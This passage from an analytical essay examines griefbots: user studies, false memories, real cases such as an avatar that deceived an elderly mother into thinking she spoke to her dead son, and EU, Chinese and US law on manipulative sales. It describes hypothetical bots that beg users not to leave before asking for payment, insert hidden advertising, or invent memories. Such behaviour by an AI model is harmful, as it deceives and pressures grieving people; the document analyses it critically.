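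Even with these delays, the conversations moved many participants, and most found first-person mode more vivid. One woman said she was "getting the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had promised to visit her after death, thanked the griefbot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. A few preferred third-person mode. One found first-person mode "almost too real", and another thought third-person mode was more like her grandmother, who had also tended to talk at her rather than with her.

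Jack Manning, who came to this research after losing his sister, had expected people to find the griefbots creepy. "I ended up being completely wrong," he says in an account of the study by the University of Colorado Boulder. The headline of Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One* suggests that the technology can provide comfort and closure. The study is decent evidence of comfort during the session but much weaker evidence of closure, because the researchers spoke to each person only once, and a feeling of closure after 20 minutes may be gone by the next morning. Politeness may also have made participants' responses slightly more favorable, since a researcher stayed on camera throughout and it is awkward to criticize a griefbot to the person who has just made it for you.

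Participants cared more about whether a griefbot sounded right than whether its facts were right. One man's griefbot had his stepfather's background correct but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman whose grandmother used to call her "mija" noticed that the griefbot's other Spanish endearments were wrong, but she let it pass. Another participant was struck when the griefbot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how it had come up with the question.

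That question would suit almost anyone who is grieving. Mediums have long relied on such remarks, which seem personal because the listener supplies the details. A griefbot may therefore need to know very little about a dead woman to produce a sentence that her daughter thinks only her mother could have said. This makes a free trial a poor test of the product, because a customer who finds the tone right may assume the rest is right too.

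The implications for adverts like the one in case D are less clear. Manning and colleagues think participants actively kept the illusion going and forgave small mistakes when they were getting what they had come for. Such users might also forgive a restaurant recommendation if it sounded like the person they had lost. But the man with the stepfather lost interest over a single greeting, much as Bianca did over the carbonara. A company that wanted to advertise through a griefbot would therefore have good reason to get the voice right first.

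Third-person mode created less distance than the researchers had planned. Some participants addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" straight away, while nobody treated a first-person griefbot as a narrator. One man asked the narrator, as if it were his grandfather, whether he was on the right path. When the reply described what his grandfather would have told him, he went along with it and said it sounded like his grandfather. But he had found the introduction "kind of uncomfortable" because a stranger was claiming to represent his grandfather. As a safeguard, then, third-person mode may put some people off without making others any more detached.

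Many participants worried about the effects of continued use. One man said he might not like the person he would become. A woman bereaved less than a year earlier preferred first-person mode but feared coming to rely on the voice. She was more worried about her brother, who months after the death was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him. She thought he might get addicted to looking for an explanation, and that "no answer would ever be enough".

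Most of the worries about over-reliance, like hers, were about somebody else. She may well be right about her brother, whom she knows far better than any researcher does. But people tend to think that others are easier to influence than they are themselves, so these fears aren't good evidence of how many users become dependent. The study also can't show whether the risk depends on who has died. The paper is inconsistent even about whom individual participants had lost. The woman who spoke of closure is listed as having lost her grandmother, but the paper describes her griefbot as imitating her mother in one place and her sister in another.

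### Months of use

Research on longer use began before today's models. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews about how grieving people had used chatbots. *Remember You*, by Yifan Li and Xingyu Lan, cites that work as evidence that griefbots can give mourners a feeling of unconditional support and somewhere private to talk.

Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China by audio call, for 40 minutes to an hour each. They found them on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. All had talked to a griefbot for at least a month, and two had done so for two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, a general chatbot from ByteDance, sometimes alongside other apps, so most were not customers of a specialist griefbot company.

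Users did much to make the griefbots resemble the people they had lost. They chose what to tell the software, and one left out her grandmother's private troubles because she thought families shouldn't air their shame. Several worked hard to reproduce a voice from old recordings. When a griefbot got something wrong, users corrected it ("Dad, you never used to talk to me this way") or found an excuse for it. One man attributed memory lapses in the griefbot of his uncle to old age.

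The simulated person was often nicer than the one who had died. A woman whose father had been stubborn and stern said she would gradually forget that side of him because she didn't want him to become like that. A griefbot built from her edited description will keep presenting him without those traits.

Li and Lan argue from this that users do more than passively receive what a company gives them. This is a fair point against critics who picture mourners as dupes. But Lindemann's worry about dependence still applies, and may be more serious, because someone who has spent a year correcting an imitation of her mother has more to lose than a new user.

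Most participants said the griefbot brought them emotional relief. One had felt guilty since her grandmother's illness, when she had thought that her grandmother might be better off dying. She told the interviewers, "I know it is not real," but talking to the imitation still made her feel forgiven.

She knew the griefbot was a machine and still felt forgiven by it, which suggests that this knowledge doesn't necessarily protect people from a griefbot's influence. Feeling forgiven was probably good for her, and it would be unkind to insist that she should have gone on feeling guilty. But another user could presumably feel reproached by a griefbot, as the woman in case C might when the imitation of her mother begs her to stay.

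Some users deliberately kept an emotional distance from the bot. A man who had made an imitation of a friend was afraid of becoming emotionally invested in it and getting hurt again. The bots' mistakes helped users keep this distance, because an answer that contradicted their memories reminded them that they were talking to software. This protection is accidental and will weaken as models make fewer mistakes.

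Li and Lan's interview questions included whether the griefbot ever made contact first and whether cost had affected people's choice of app. Both questions are directly relevant to manipulation, but Li and Lan report no findings on either.

### Memories of things that never happened

One of Li and Lan's participants, the woman who called her griefbot a crutch, showed it an old photograph. The griefbot, which imitated her grandmother, replied that it had been very windy that day. It said her grandmother had told her to wear her scarf, but she had refused and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this. She asked the interviewers whether she had forgotten it, or "did the agent invent it?"

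The software had only the information she had given it about that day. If the picture showed a scarf, the software only had to make up a story about it. But the story was plausible, and her grandmother could no longer confirm or deny it.

The philosopher Helena Ward uses the term "mnemonic distortion" for the danger that a griefbot's misrepresentations of a dead person will enter the user's memory, so that part of the user's idea of that person comes from the software. At worst, the new material replaces what the user remembered before. Ward's paper on it came out in November 2026, and SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out the argument at length.

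Some of a griefbot's replies repeat what the dead person wrote, some extend the person's views to new subjects, and some are invented, but the language model writes them all in the same style and they all appear to come from the same speaker. Ward calls this "boundary conflation" and compares it to reading a biography of an author whom the reader already knows well. Because much of the book matches what she knows, she believes the rest, including a few passages that somebody made up and didn't mark. Her picture of the author changes, and she can't tell which changes came from the invented passages.

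Ward adds that people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, that they think a source is more capable if it responds to them, and that grief can make it harder to think clearly. The last claim is probably the weakest, because there is little direct evidence on how much grief impairs judgement, and many users are years past their loss.

Ward claims that griefbots pose a distinctive risk to memory because the user didn't write the false material and can't easily check it. Ward accepts that memory was already unreliable, since people fill in gaps and a brother's version of a family holiday can alter his sister's. But the brother speaks as himself, so his sister can allow for his tendency to exaggerate, whereas a griefbot in first-person mode seems to speak as the dead person, the one person who would have known.

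Ward argues that a woman who uses a griefbot only to feel close to her father, and not for information, will still get new claims about him whether she wants them or not. If she asks what he thinks of today's news, she will get an opinion to attribute to him, which a photograph can't give her.

Manning and colleagues' results strengthen Ward's argument. Their participants checked a griefbot's tone closely but hardly checked its facts, and they often asked about things they had never known about the dead person. Invented details could most easily get into the answers to those questions.

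But the evidence that griefbots change memories is thin. The woman with the scarf hadn't acquired a false memory when she was interviewed. She was unsure, and she suspected the software. Li and Lan don't report how many other participants had similar doubts. Rebecca Nolan, the woman who was building a griefbot of her father when her mother fell ill, knew that one of her bot's stories was false. In *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026), she says the bot described putting up a tent on a camping trip when she was young. She repeatedly told it to stick to its data, and ended up fighting with it.

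Experiments outside grief research show that chatbots can create false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, five of them misleading. Some participants answered a generative chatbot, others filled in a survey, and others were in a control group. The chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36.4 percent of their responses. A week later the false memories were just as numerous, and people still held them more confidently than the control group did. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes related work on chatbots designed to insert small falsehoods into a conversation.

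Griefbots could distort memory less than these experiments suggest, or more. The effect could be weaker because the researchers set out to mislead people, whereas a griefbot's false statements are unintended. It could be stronger because the participants had watched the video shortly before, whereas a mourner may be trying to recall an afternoon from thirty years ago. Mourners also love the person the griefbot imitates and may talk to it every night. Researchers could test this simply and directly by asking people to write down what they remember of certain days, then asking again after they have used a griefbot for some months, preferably checking the answers with a sibling who was there.

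Even if griefbots change memories, the scarf wouldn't be manipulation, because nobody was trying to get the woman to do anything. It might not do much harm either, since a false memory of a windy day is a small thing and some people would be glad of it. An invented apology from a violent father would be much more serious, because his daughter might forgive him because of it.

The same ability would be more troubling in a company that sold advertising. Suppose the imitation of the grandmother in case D had said, "We always used to order from there on Sundays." The grandson doesn't remember any of their many Sundays very clearly, so he couldn't easily rule this out. He would then have a false sentimental reason to order, in addition to the false recommendation.

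### Four cases

Zhang Xinyu's experience is among the most favourable that journalists have reported. AFP's *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'* describes how Zhang, 47, felt depressed and lonely after her father died of cancer. She went to the company Super Brain, which made an avatar that looks and sounds like him. Two years later, she told AFP that talking to it had made her feel "fully recharged in an instant". Some friends worried that she would never move on and called the avatar false comfort. She answered that the love behind the comfort is real even if the comfort is simulated.

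Zhang knows what the avatar is, sought it out herself and is pleased with it. Her case is evidence against the idea that a griefbot can comfort only people who are fooled by it. It is weaker evidence that the avatar relieved her depression, which might have eased over two years anyway.

Super Brain also made an avatar of a man who had died in a car accident, and his family used it to video-call his elderly mother. The avatar copied his speech and movements so well that she believed she was talking to her son. A clip of the call spread across Chinese social media in April 2026, and a related hashtag drew more than 90 million views. The company's founder, Zhang Zewei, described the call as a "well-intentioned lie." He said that Super Brain always gets consent from the dead person's family, but the mother, who was also family, did not know the caller was an avatar.

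The relatives may have acted out of love, and families hid deaths from frail parents long before software could help. But this family has to keep up an imitation of her son as well as hide his death. She may ask when he is coming to visit, and the longer the calls go on, the more the family needs the company. She also can't grieve for him because she doesn't know he has died, so it would be odd to treat her case as evidence about how griefbots affect grief.

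Nolan's father died when she was 14, and she began training the bot 15 years later on recordings he had made. She now wishes she hadn't. She used to talk to him in her head, telling him about her life and imagining his replies. Since she made the bot, she says, it is as if he "has been removed outside of me and lives inside of a computer".

In the terms of research on continuing bonds, the bot seems to have turned an internalised bond into an external one. Nolan's account alone can't show that this is common, and her mother's illness was surely affecting her at the time. But critics and companies mostly overlook this kind of harm. Nolan lost a private habit that was free and that nobody could discontinue. She didn't become addicted, lose money or mistake the bot for her father. Nobody manipulated her into using the bot, since she built it herself, so a rule against manipulative selling wouldn't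 have helped her.

The best-known meeting of this kind took place on South Korean television in 2020, when a mother put on a virtual-reality headset and met a computer-generated version of her dead daughter. Viewers disagreed about whether it was kind or cruel. Unlike a griefbot subscription, it was a single event with a planned ending, so the mother couldn't be charged for another month. However, the producers had an interest in her crying, because it was material for their programme.

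### What people say about griefbots they haven't used

Most people have never used a griefbot, so surveys of the public mainly record what people imagine it would be like. Beauchemin reports a 2026 poll in which most Canadians said they wouldn't turn to a griefbot to heal the pain of losing their partner. Manning and colleagues cite survey research in which older people were more likely to object on ethical grounds, and the main attractions were emotional support, relief from bad feelings and escapism. Escapism will worry anyone who thinks griefbots help people avoid accepting a death.

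In October 2024, Lu and colleagues interviewed 25 people in Guangdong, China, all with university degrees. Twenty-three had lost someone. The researchers did not specifically recruit griefbot users, and they asked about a hypothetical service. Participants thought griefbots might comfort people after a sudden death or let them say a goodbye they had missed, but also feared dependence and being trapped in the past. Few were simply for or against griefbots. Lu and colleagues conclude that participants attributed both the comfort and the risk to a griefbot's ability to make a dead person seem present.

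Nine of the 25 were nurses or doctors, and they disagreed. One nurse thought a griefbot could help with the regret of never having said goodbye. Another dismissed it as "just a collection of data" and said we can remember the dead in our hearts. The nurses and doctors have probably seen many deaths, but they were answering questions about an imagined product, so their opinions shouldn't count as clinical evidence about a real one.

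Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, co-author of the paper behind case D, held workshops and focus groups over dinner in three countries. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Designing Responsible AI for Death and Grief*, participants in all three worried about addiction, emotional harm and commercialisation.

Imagined and actual use of griefbots are easy to confuse, especially when a study covers both. *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning* (Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, 2026), for example, draws on press reports about actual users and new interviews with potential users. These sources are reasonable for exploring what griefbots mean to people, but they are poor evidence of how griefbots affect users, because journalists choose striking stories and potential users can only guess at the effects.

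These guesses may be wrong in either direction. Manning expected his participants to be uncomfortable, but most of them weren't. Nolan built a griefbot and regretted it. A Canadian who tells a pollster that she would never use one might feel differently six days after her husband's death, when an advert offers her his voice. Critics could say the advert caught her at a weak moment, while defenders could say she hadn't known what she would want. The poll can't show which side is right, but it does suggest that an advert like the one in case B would mostly reach people who would have said no if asked beforehand.

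### Who is missing from the studies

The studies by Manning and colleagues and by Li and Lan included 42 people in total, none of them over 50. Twenty-three had lost a grandparent and one had lost a boyfriend. None had lost a spouse or a child, although losing a partner or child is among the stronger predictors of prolonged grief. The studies therefore included no one like the widower in case B and none of the bereaved parents whom critics worry about most. They probably also missed many of the people with most to gain from griefbots.

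Neither team measured grief with a standard questionnaire before or after participants used a griefbot, or compared them with similar mourners who didn't use one. A comparison group matters because many people improve anyway, as they did on placebo in Shear's largest trial. Li and Lan's participants had used griefbots for longer than Manning and colleagues' participants, but they described those months from memory in one interview.

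The way Li and Lan recruited could also have made griefbots look better than they are. They looked for people who discuss digital mourning online, and they point out that such people may be unusually open to new technology. They also required at least a month of use, so anyone who gave up sooner couldn't take part. Suppose that 100 mourners try a griefbot, that 60 stop within a month because it is upsetting or dull, and that 34 of the other 40 find it comforting. Interviewers who talk only to those 40 will hear that it comforts 85 percent of users, when it comforted 34 percent of the people who tried it. (These numbers are invented.)

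The one-month rule also excludes some satisfied people. A man who wanted to say goodbye to his wife, did so in one evening and never opened the app again would have been ineligible, though griefbots may work best for users like him.

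## What the law already says about selling to someone in grief

Griefbot companies have to obey consumer law wherever they sell, and newer rules on AI in the European Union, China and some American states. Legislators wrote almost none of these laws with griefbots in mind, so it isn't obvious how they apply to the obituary advert (case B), the plea to stay (case C) and the hidden recommendation (case D).

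### Exploiting a misfortune under EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) is the most relevant European rule, though it predates the first griefbot. It bans aggressive selling. Selling is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly restrict a consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. Undue influence means using a position of power to pressure someone, even without threatening force.

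Article 9 of the Directive lists what a court or regulator must consider when deciding whether a company did this. The list includes the timing and persistence of the approach and any unreasonable obstacles to ending a contract. It also includes, under Article 9(c), whether the company knowingly exploited a misfortune "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement" to influence her decision.

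A griefbot company almost always has that knowledge, because customers have to tell it who has died. In case B, the company found the widower through his wife's obituary. The main exceptions are archives like the one in case A, whose buyers may not be bereaved, and general chatbots. If a man tells ChatGPT about his cousin's death, perhaps no employee will ever read it, and it isn't clear whether a company is "aware" of something that only its software has processed. But a company would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the death if its software used that information to decide what to say next.

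It is less certain that the misfortune is grave enough. A court would probably accept that the death of a man's wife six days earlier is grave enough, without requiring a test of his memory. But evidence that grief impairs buying decisions is limited, and the argument weakens with time. A company could fairly say that Joshua Barbeau's judgement was as good as anyone's eight years after his fiancée's death.

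Profiting from a known misfortune also isn't illegal by itself, as when a florist sells a widow a wreath. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that making phone customers sign their contracts while the courier waited wasn't aggressive by itself. The sale would be aggressive if the courier actively pressured them, for instance by warning that they would get worse terms if they delayed. A griefbot company therefore breaks this rule only if it uses the death to pressure the customer.

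Other parts of the Directive also protect mourners, though they don't mention misfortune. Companies can't make misleading claims, disguise adverts, or falsely claim that a product cures an illness. The last ban would cover a company that falsely promised to cure prolonged grief disorder. It less clearly covers Séance AI's "closure, comfort, and healing", because that wording is vaguer and ordinary grief isn't an illness.

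Britain adopted the same rules as an EU member and has since replaced its version with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which has banned aggressive selling in similar terms since April 2025. Under the Act, people can also count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, which fits bereavement better than the Directive's list of infirmity, age and credulity. The CMA can now decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10 percent of its global turnover without going to court first.

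### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation outright since February 2025. A company breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if all four of these conditions hold:

- It puts an AI system on the EU market, supplies one for use there, or uses one.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to one she wouldn't otherwise have made.
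- This causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission says a technique can be manipulative even if the person notices it, as long as she can't resist it, so the company in case C couldn't defend itself by pointing out that the woman knew she was talking to software. Nobody has to intend the manipulation either. A chatbot may have picked it up from its training data, or learned it because people rewarded manipulative replies. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions, a test similar to Marcia Baron's standard of recklessness.

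The harm condition is much harder to meet. Psychological and financial harm both count, and the Commission considers the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the victims are. In one of its examples, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour may cause significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour. In another, a humanlike and engaging companion app is unlikely to cause significant harm if it doesn't foster unhealthy attachment. Many griefbots could fall between these two examples, and no long-term studies show where. One month's unwanted subscription is surely not significant harm, but a year of lost sleep and neglected friends might be.

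Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision. But the ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't mention grief.

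Bereavement on its own doesn't seem to count as a social or economic situation. The Commission mainly uses that term for membership of a group, such as people in extreme poverty or an ethnic minority, though temporary unemployment or serious debt may also count. It excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them. The guidelines don't mention bereavement, but the same reasoning applies to it, though this is a strange reason to leave mourners unprotected.

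Some mourners could qualify for other reasons. An 85-year-old widower may be vulnerable because of his age, and a widow may be vulnerable because her husband's death left her deep in debt. Someone disabled for years by prolonged grief might also qualify, because disability includes long-term mental impairments. But a regulator would have to show that the company exploited the age, debt or disability, and not only the grief. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a), so a mourner outside the listed groups would have to rely on that broader ban and its additional test.

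The Act also requires companion chatbot providers in the EU to disclose that their products aren't human. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* dates this duty from 2 August 2026. Most griefbot users already know they aren't talking to a human. The Commission accepts that some people could still be deceived or manipulated despite the notice.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

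The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal from 11 November, would replace the 2005 Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state and keeps the rules on aggressive selling. The European Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on it, and it would not apply until a year after entering into force.

*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes two proposed changes that matter for mourners. The first would include people whose judgement is impaired by a grave misfortune in the test for vulnerable consumers, using the words of Article 9(c). This would mostly turn an interpretation into law, because the Commission's guidance already treats the current list as open-ended. The second would ban any online interface that is likely to manipulate consumers, which could cover the plea to stay without proof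 that grief had impaired the woman's judgement.

The proposal would restrict the obituary advert less than seemed likely. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission asked the public about targeted adverts that exploit personal problems or negative mental states. The Commission's preferred plan included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising covers only minors and sensitive data, such as health records. The proposal might therefore ban an advert aimed at someone with a diagnosed grief disorder, but probably not one aimed at a man whose wife has just died.

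### China's rules on companion AI

China's rules are the most specific. Its Interim Measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. That is close to a definition of a griefbot. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the measures article by article.

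Companies can't use emotional manipulation to get users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and can't continue the conversation to keep her there, which comes close to banning farewell pressure. Companies must also tell users that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been using it. They must normally give notice before closing a service, so griefbot users would have some time to prepare for what Manevich and Haber call a secondary loss.

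Another rule forbids companies to induce emotional dependence, but it may be hard to apply to griefbots. A new user of an ordinary companion app has no prior relationship with the character, but a widow was attached to her husband long before she opened an app that imitates him. A regulator would have to work out how much of her dependence the company had caused.

Companies in China can't offer virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18. Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary in favour of the ban, objects to apps that profit from young people's wish for attention and leave them less able to cope with real relationships. This is a better argument against virtual girlfriends than against a griefbot of a child's dead father. Latham & Watkins describe the ban as absolute, so a Chinese company apparently couldn't offer Jason Gowin's children the version of himself he made for them,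 even with his consent.

The December 2025 draft went further and would have stopped companies from imitating the relatives or acquaintances of elderly users, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026). The regulators appear to have dropped this ban. In Latham & Watkins' summary, the final article on elderly users requires guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings, prompt help and respect for their rights, but does not ban imitating relatives.

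The draft ban would have stopped Super Brain from calling an elderly mother and posing as her dead son. It would also have stopped a 75-year-old widower from choosing to talk to an imitation of his wife, though he might be capable of making that decision. The final Measures distinguish between these cases better, because they require a company to tell the mother that she is talking to AI. Super Brain's call became public three months before that rule took effect.

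The Measures give special protection to children and elderly people, but not to the bereaved. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single standard, and proposes considering people's mental state as well. That could bring some mourners under special protection. It could also require companies to assess their customers' mental health, which many mourners wouldn't welcome.

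In April 2026, China's internet regulator published a separate draft on "digital humans", virtual figures that imitate people's appearance, voice and behaviour. It took comments until 6 May. The draft would forbid anyone to use a figure with a specific person's identifiable traits without that person's consent (Tang, 2026, *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*). It would also require a constant "digital human" label on interactive services.

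Tang's account includes no special rule for the dead, who can't consent. If the draft required the dead person's own consent, it could stop most video griefbots made after a death. If relatives could consent instead, it might change little, since Super Brain says it already gets the family's agreement. Under China's Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can already sue over the misuse of that person's name or likeness.

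### What American law covers

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that is likely to affect their choices. If a company aims its marketing at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Its 1983 policy statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures. The FTC should therefore judge an advert hinting that a griefbot puts people in touch with the dead by how a reasonable mourner would understand it.

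Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Small financial losses can count as substantial if they affect many people, but the FTC doesn't usually count emotional distress alone. A griefbot company could argue that users can avoid a bot's plea by closing the app. The best reply is that users can't reasonably avoid the injury if the company designed the plea to keep them from closing the app.

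The Funeral Rule almost certainly doesn't cover companies that sell only griefbots. It applies to businesses that sell both funeral goods and funeral services, and funeral services means caring for a body and arranging a ceremony or burial. A funeral home that also sold griefbots would still have to follow the Rule for its funerals, and the Rule might cover an avatar it supplied to speak at the service. But it wouldn't apply to conversations the family had with the avatar at home six months later.

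Another federal law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, covers subscriptions. Companies must explain the terms before taking a customer's payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC lawsuit over how it enrolled people in Prime and made it difficult to cancel.

The FTC also tried to introduce a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. An early version included a provision that would have stopped companies from giving a customer reasons to stay when she tried to cancel, unless she had agreed to hear them. That provision would have been useful against a griefbot that begged her not to cancel, but the FTC removed it before adopting the rule.

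Some states have laws on companion chatbots. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, as most griefbots can. According to CTILS, its main duties require companies to tell users that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break.

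This law gives an adult who knows that her griefbot is software little protection beyond the suicide procedure. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares Chinese rules with the laws in California and New York. 辛 argues that the American approach lets people decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. This seems a fair description of the two state laws, though the FTC's powers are broader.

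### The three sales

| Sale | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: obituary advert | Probably legal under consumer law, but may break data protection law | Probably not covered by the Measures | Probably legal |
| C: plea to stay | Probably illegal as aggressive selling | Illegal | Doubtful |
| D: hidden recommendation | Illegal as hidden advertising | Illegal under advertising law | Illegal as deception |

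*These are judgements about how the rules apply, since no court has considered these invented sales.*

The hidden recommendation in case D is the easiest to judge, because all three systems require companies to make adverts recognisable. The grandson ordered dinner because he thought the recommendation was the kind of thing his grandmother would say. The company could say that he accepted terms mentioning adverts, but those terms didn't identify this particular sentence as an advert.

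None of this depends on whether he is grieving, so regulators don't have to prove anything about his state of mind. But that also limits what they can demand. The company would probably comply by putting the word "advert" beside the recommendation, even if the label didn't remove his misplaced trust. The AI Act's ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply either, because an unnecessary takeaway isn't significant harm.

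China's rules are the clearest on the plea to stay. A regulator there wouldn't have to prove that the woman was grieving, that the plea harmed her or that it worked. The company would have a weak defence if it argued that "I'm going to bed" is part of a conversation and not a request to leave, since she had also said she wouldn't be subscribing and the bot had recognised that she was leaving when it begged her not to go.

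In the EU, the plea fits Article 9(c) well. The company knows that her mother has died, it controls the voice she doesn't want to lose, and it uses that voice to pressure her just before asking for her card number. A regulator would have to show that the pressure was likely to change a typical customer's decision, but not that it changed hers. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments would help only a little, because the message most like this plea had a weak effect and participants didn't have to decide whether to buy anything. The company's own records of how many people subscribed after a plea would be much better evidence.

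The FTC would have more trouble challenging the plea. The woman knows that software wrote it, and it makes no false claim about the price or the product. The immediate financial loss is one month's fee, and she could have closed the app. The FTC could add up the losses of all the customers who gave in, but it would still have to persuade a court that those customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the losses.

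The obituary advert is the hardest to challenge. It is truthful and easy to ignore, and a single advert puts hardly any pressure on the widower, so the company is in much the same position as the florist. If the company sent him the advert every evening for a month, a European case against it for aggressive selling would be much stronger. China's Measures regulate how a company provides its service, and the widower isn't a user yet.

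European data protection law may be more useful, because the company used the widower's personal information to match the obituary to his phone. The Commission's guidelines cite a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice found that Meta needed users' consent to personalise adverts with data from outside its social network. A court might apply similar reasoning here, because the widower never consented to anything. This would protect his privacy whether or not grief had impaired his judgement.

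The guidelines also give an example about manipulation that comes close to this case. It describes software that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are more likely to buy. The company in case B has inferred grief from an obituary but hasn't raised the price. Even if it had, a regulator would still need to show significant harm.

### Fines and decided cases

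A company that breaks the AI Act's ban on manipulation can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But for start-ups and other small companies, the limit is whichever is lower, so a griefbot start-up with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

The maximum fine for cross-border breaches of EU consumer law must be at least 4 percent of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission itself impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

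China's fines are much smaller. Under the Measures, companies that commit serious violations or refuse to correct them can face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum doubles if a violation endangers people's life and health and has harmful consequences. At the later prices reported for Super Brain's avatars, $15,000 is the revenue from 11 to 21 avatars. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing its service, which is a much greater threat, but its users would then lose their griefbots.

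In the United States, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has also broken a specific rule or statute, such as the one on subscriptions. The FTC can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys. California's chatbot law lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

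No court or regulator in any of these systems appears to have decided a case about selling a griefbot to a mourner. In one of the closest cases, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Eugenia Kuyda's company and the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025. The fine was for how Luka handled personal data and for its failure to keep children out, not for anything a chatbot said to keep an adult talking. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from the time people spend on them. The inquiry focused on children and teenagers, and the FTC didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

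Cases often begin with complaints, and mourners may be unlikely to make them. The woman in case C may not know that the plea could be illegal, and one month's subscription isn't worth a lawsuit. She may also feel disloyal reporting something that speaks in her mother's voice. A regulator that relies on complaints could therefore miss cases like hers. The FTC's undercover visits to funeral homes didn't depend on complaints.

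## Which limits on design and sales the evidence supports

The obituary advert in case B is probably legal in most places, and American regulators would have trouble challenging the plea to stay in case C. Researchers and campaigners have proposed limits stricter than the law, but hardly anyone has tested them on mourners.

How much evidence a limit needs depends on what people would lose if it turned out not to help. Users would lose almost nothing if a griefbot were stopped from begging them to stay, so moderate evidence is enough for that limit. Much better evidence is needed to keep a widower from using a griefbot at all, because that could deny him real comfort.

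### Two sets of recommendations

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want companies to warn users about risks before the first conversation, admit only adults and retire griefbots respectfully. They also propose requiring consent from both the person the griefbot imitates and whoever is meant to talk to it. Under that rule, the son who got a barrage of reminders from his dead father's griefbot would have had to agree before the company contacted him. Since a company can hardly verify what a dead person wanted, they suggest asking the customer, for instance, whether the dead person ever discussed with them how they wanted to be remembered.

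Their method is design fiction, which means inventing a plausible product and working out what could go wrong. This is a good way to discover problems, such as a twenty-year contract that the children can't cancel, but it can't show how common a problem is or whether the proposed solution works.

Spitale and Germani are stricter. In their view, an acceptable griefbot starts with a decision the person made while alive and uses only material that person agreed to share. It is private, clearly artificial, and meant for remembrance or grief support. The heirs can change, pause or retire it, and the company is only its custodian. The griefbot shouldn't simulate new memories or develop beyond the limits the dead person set.

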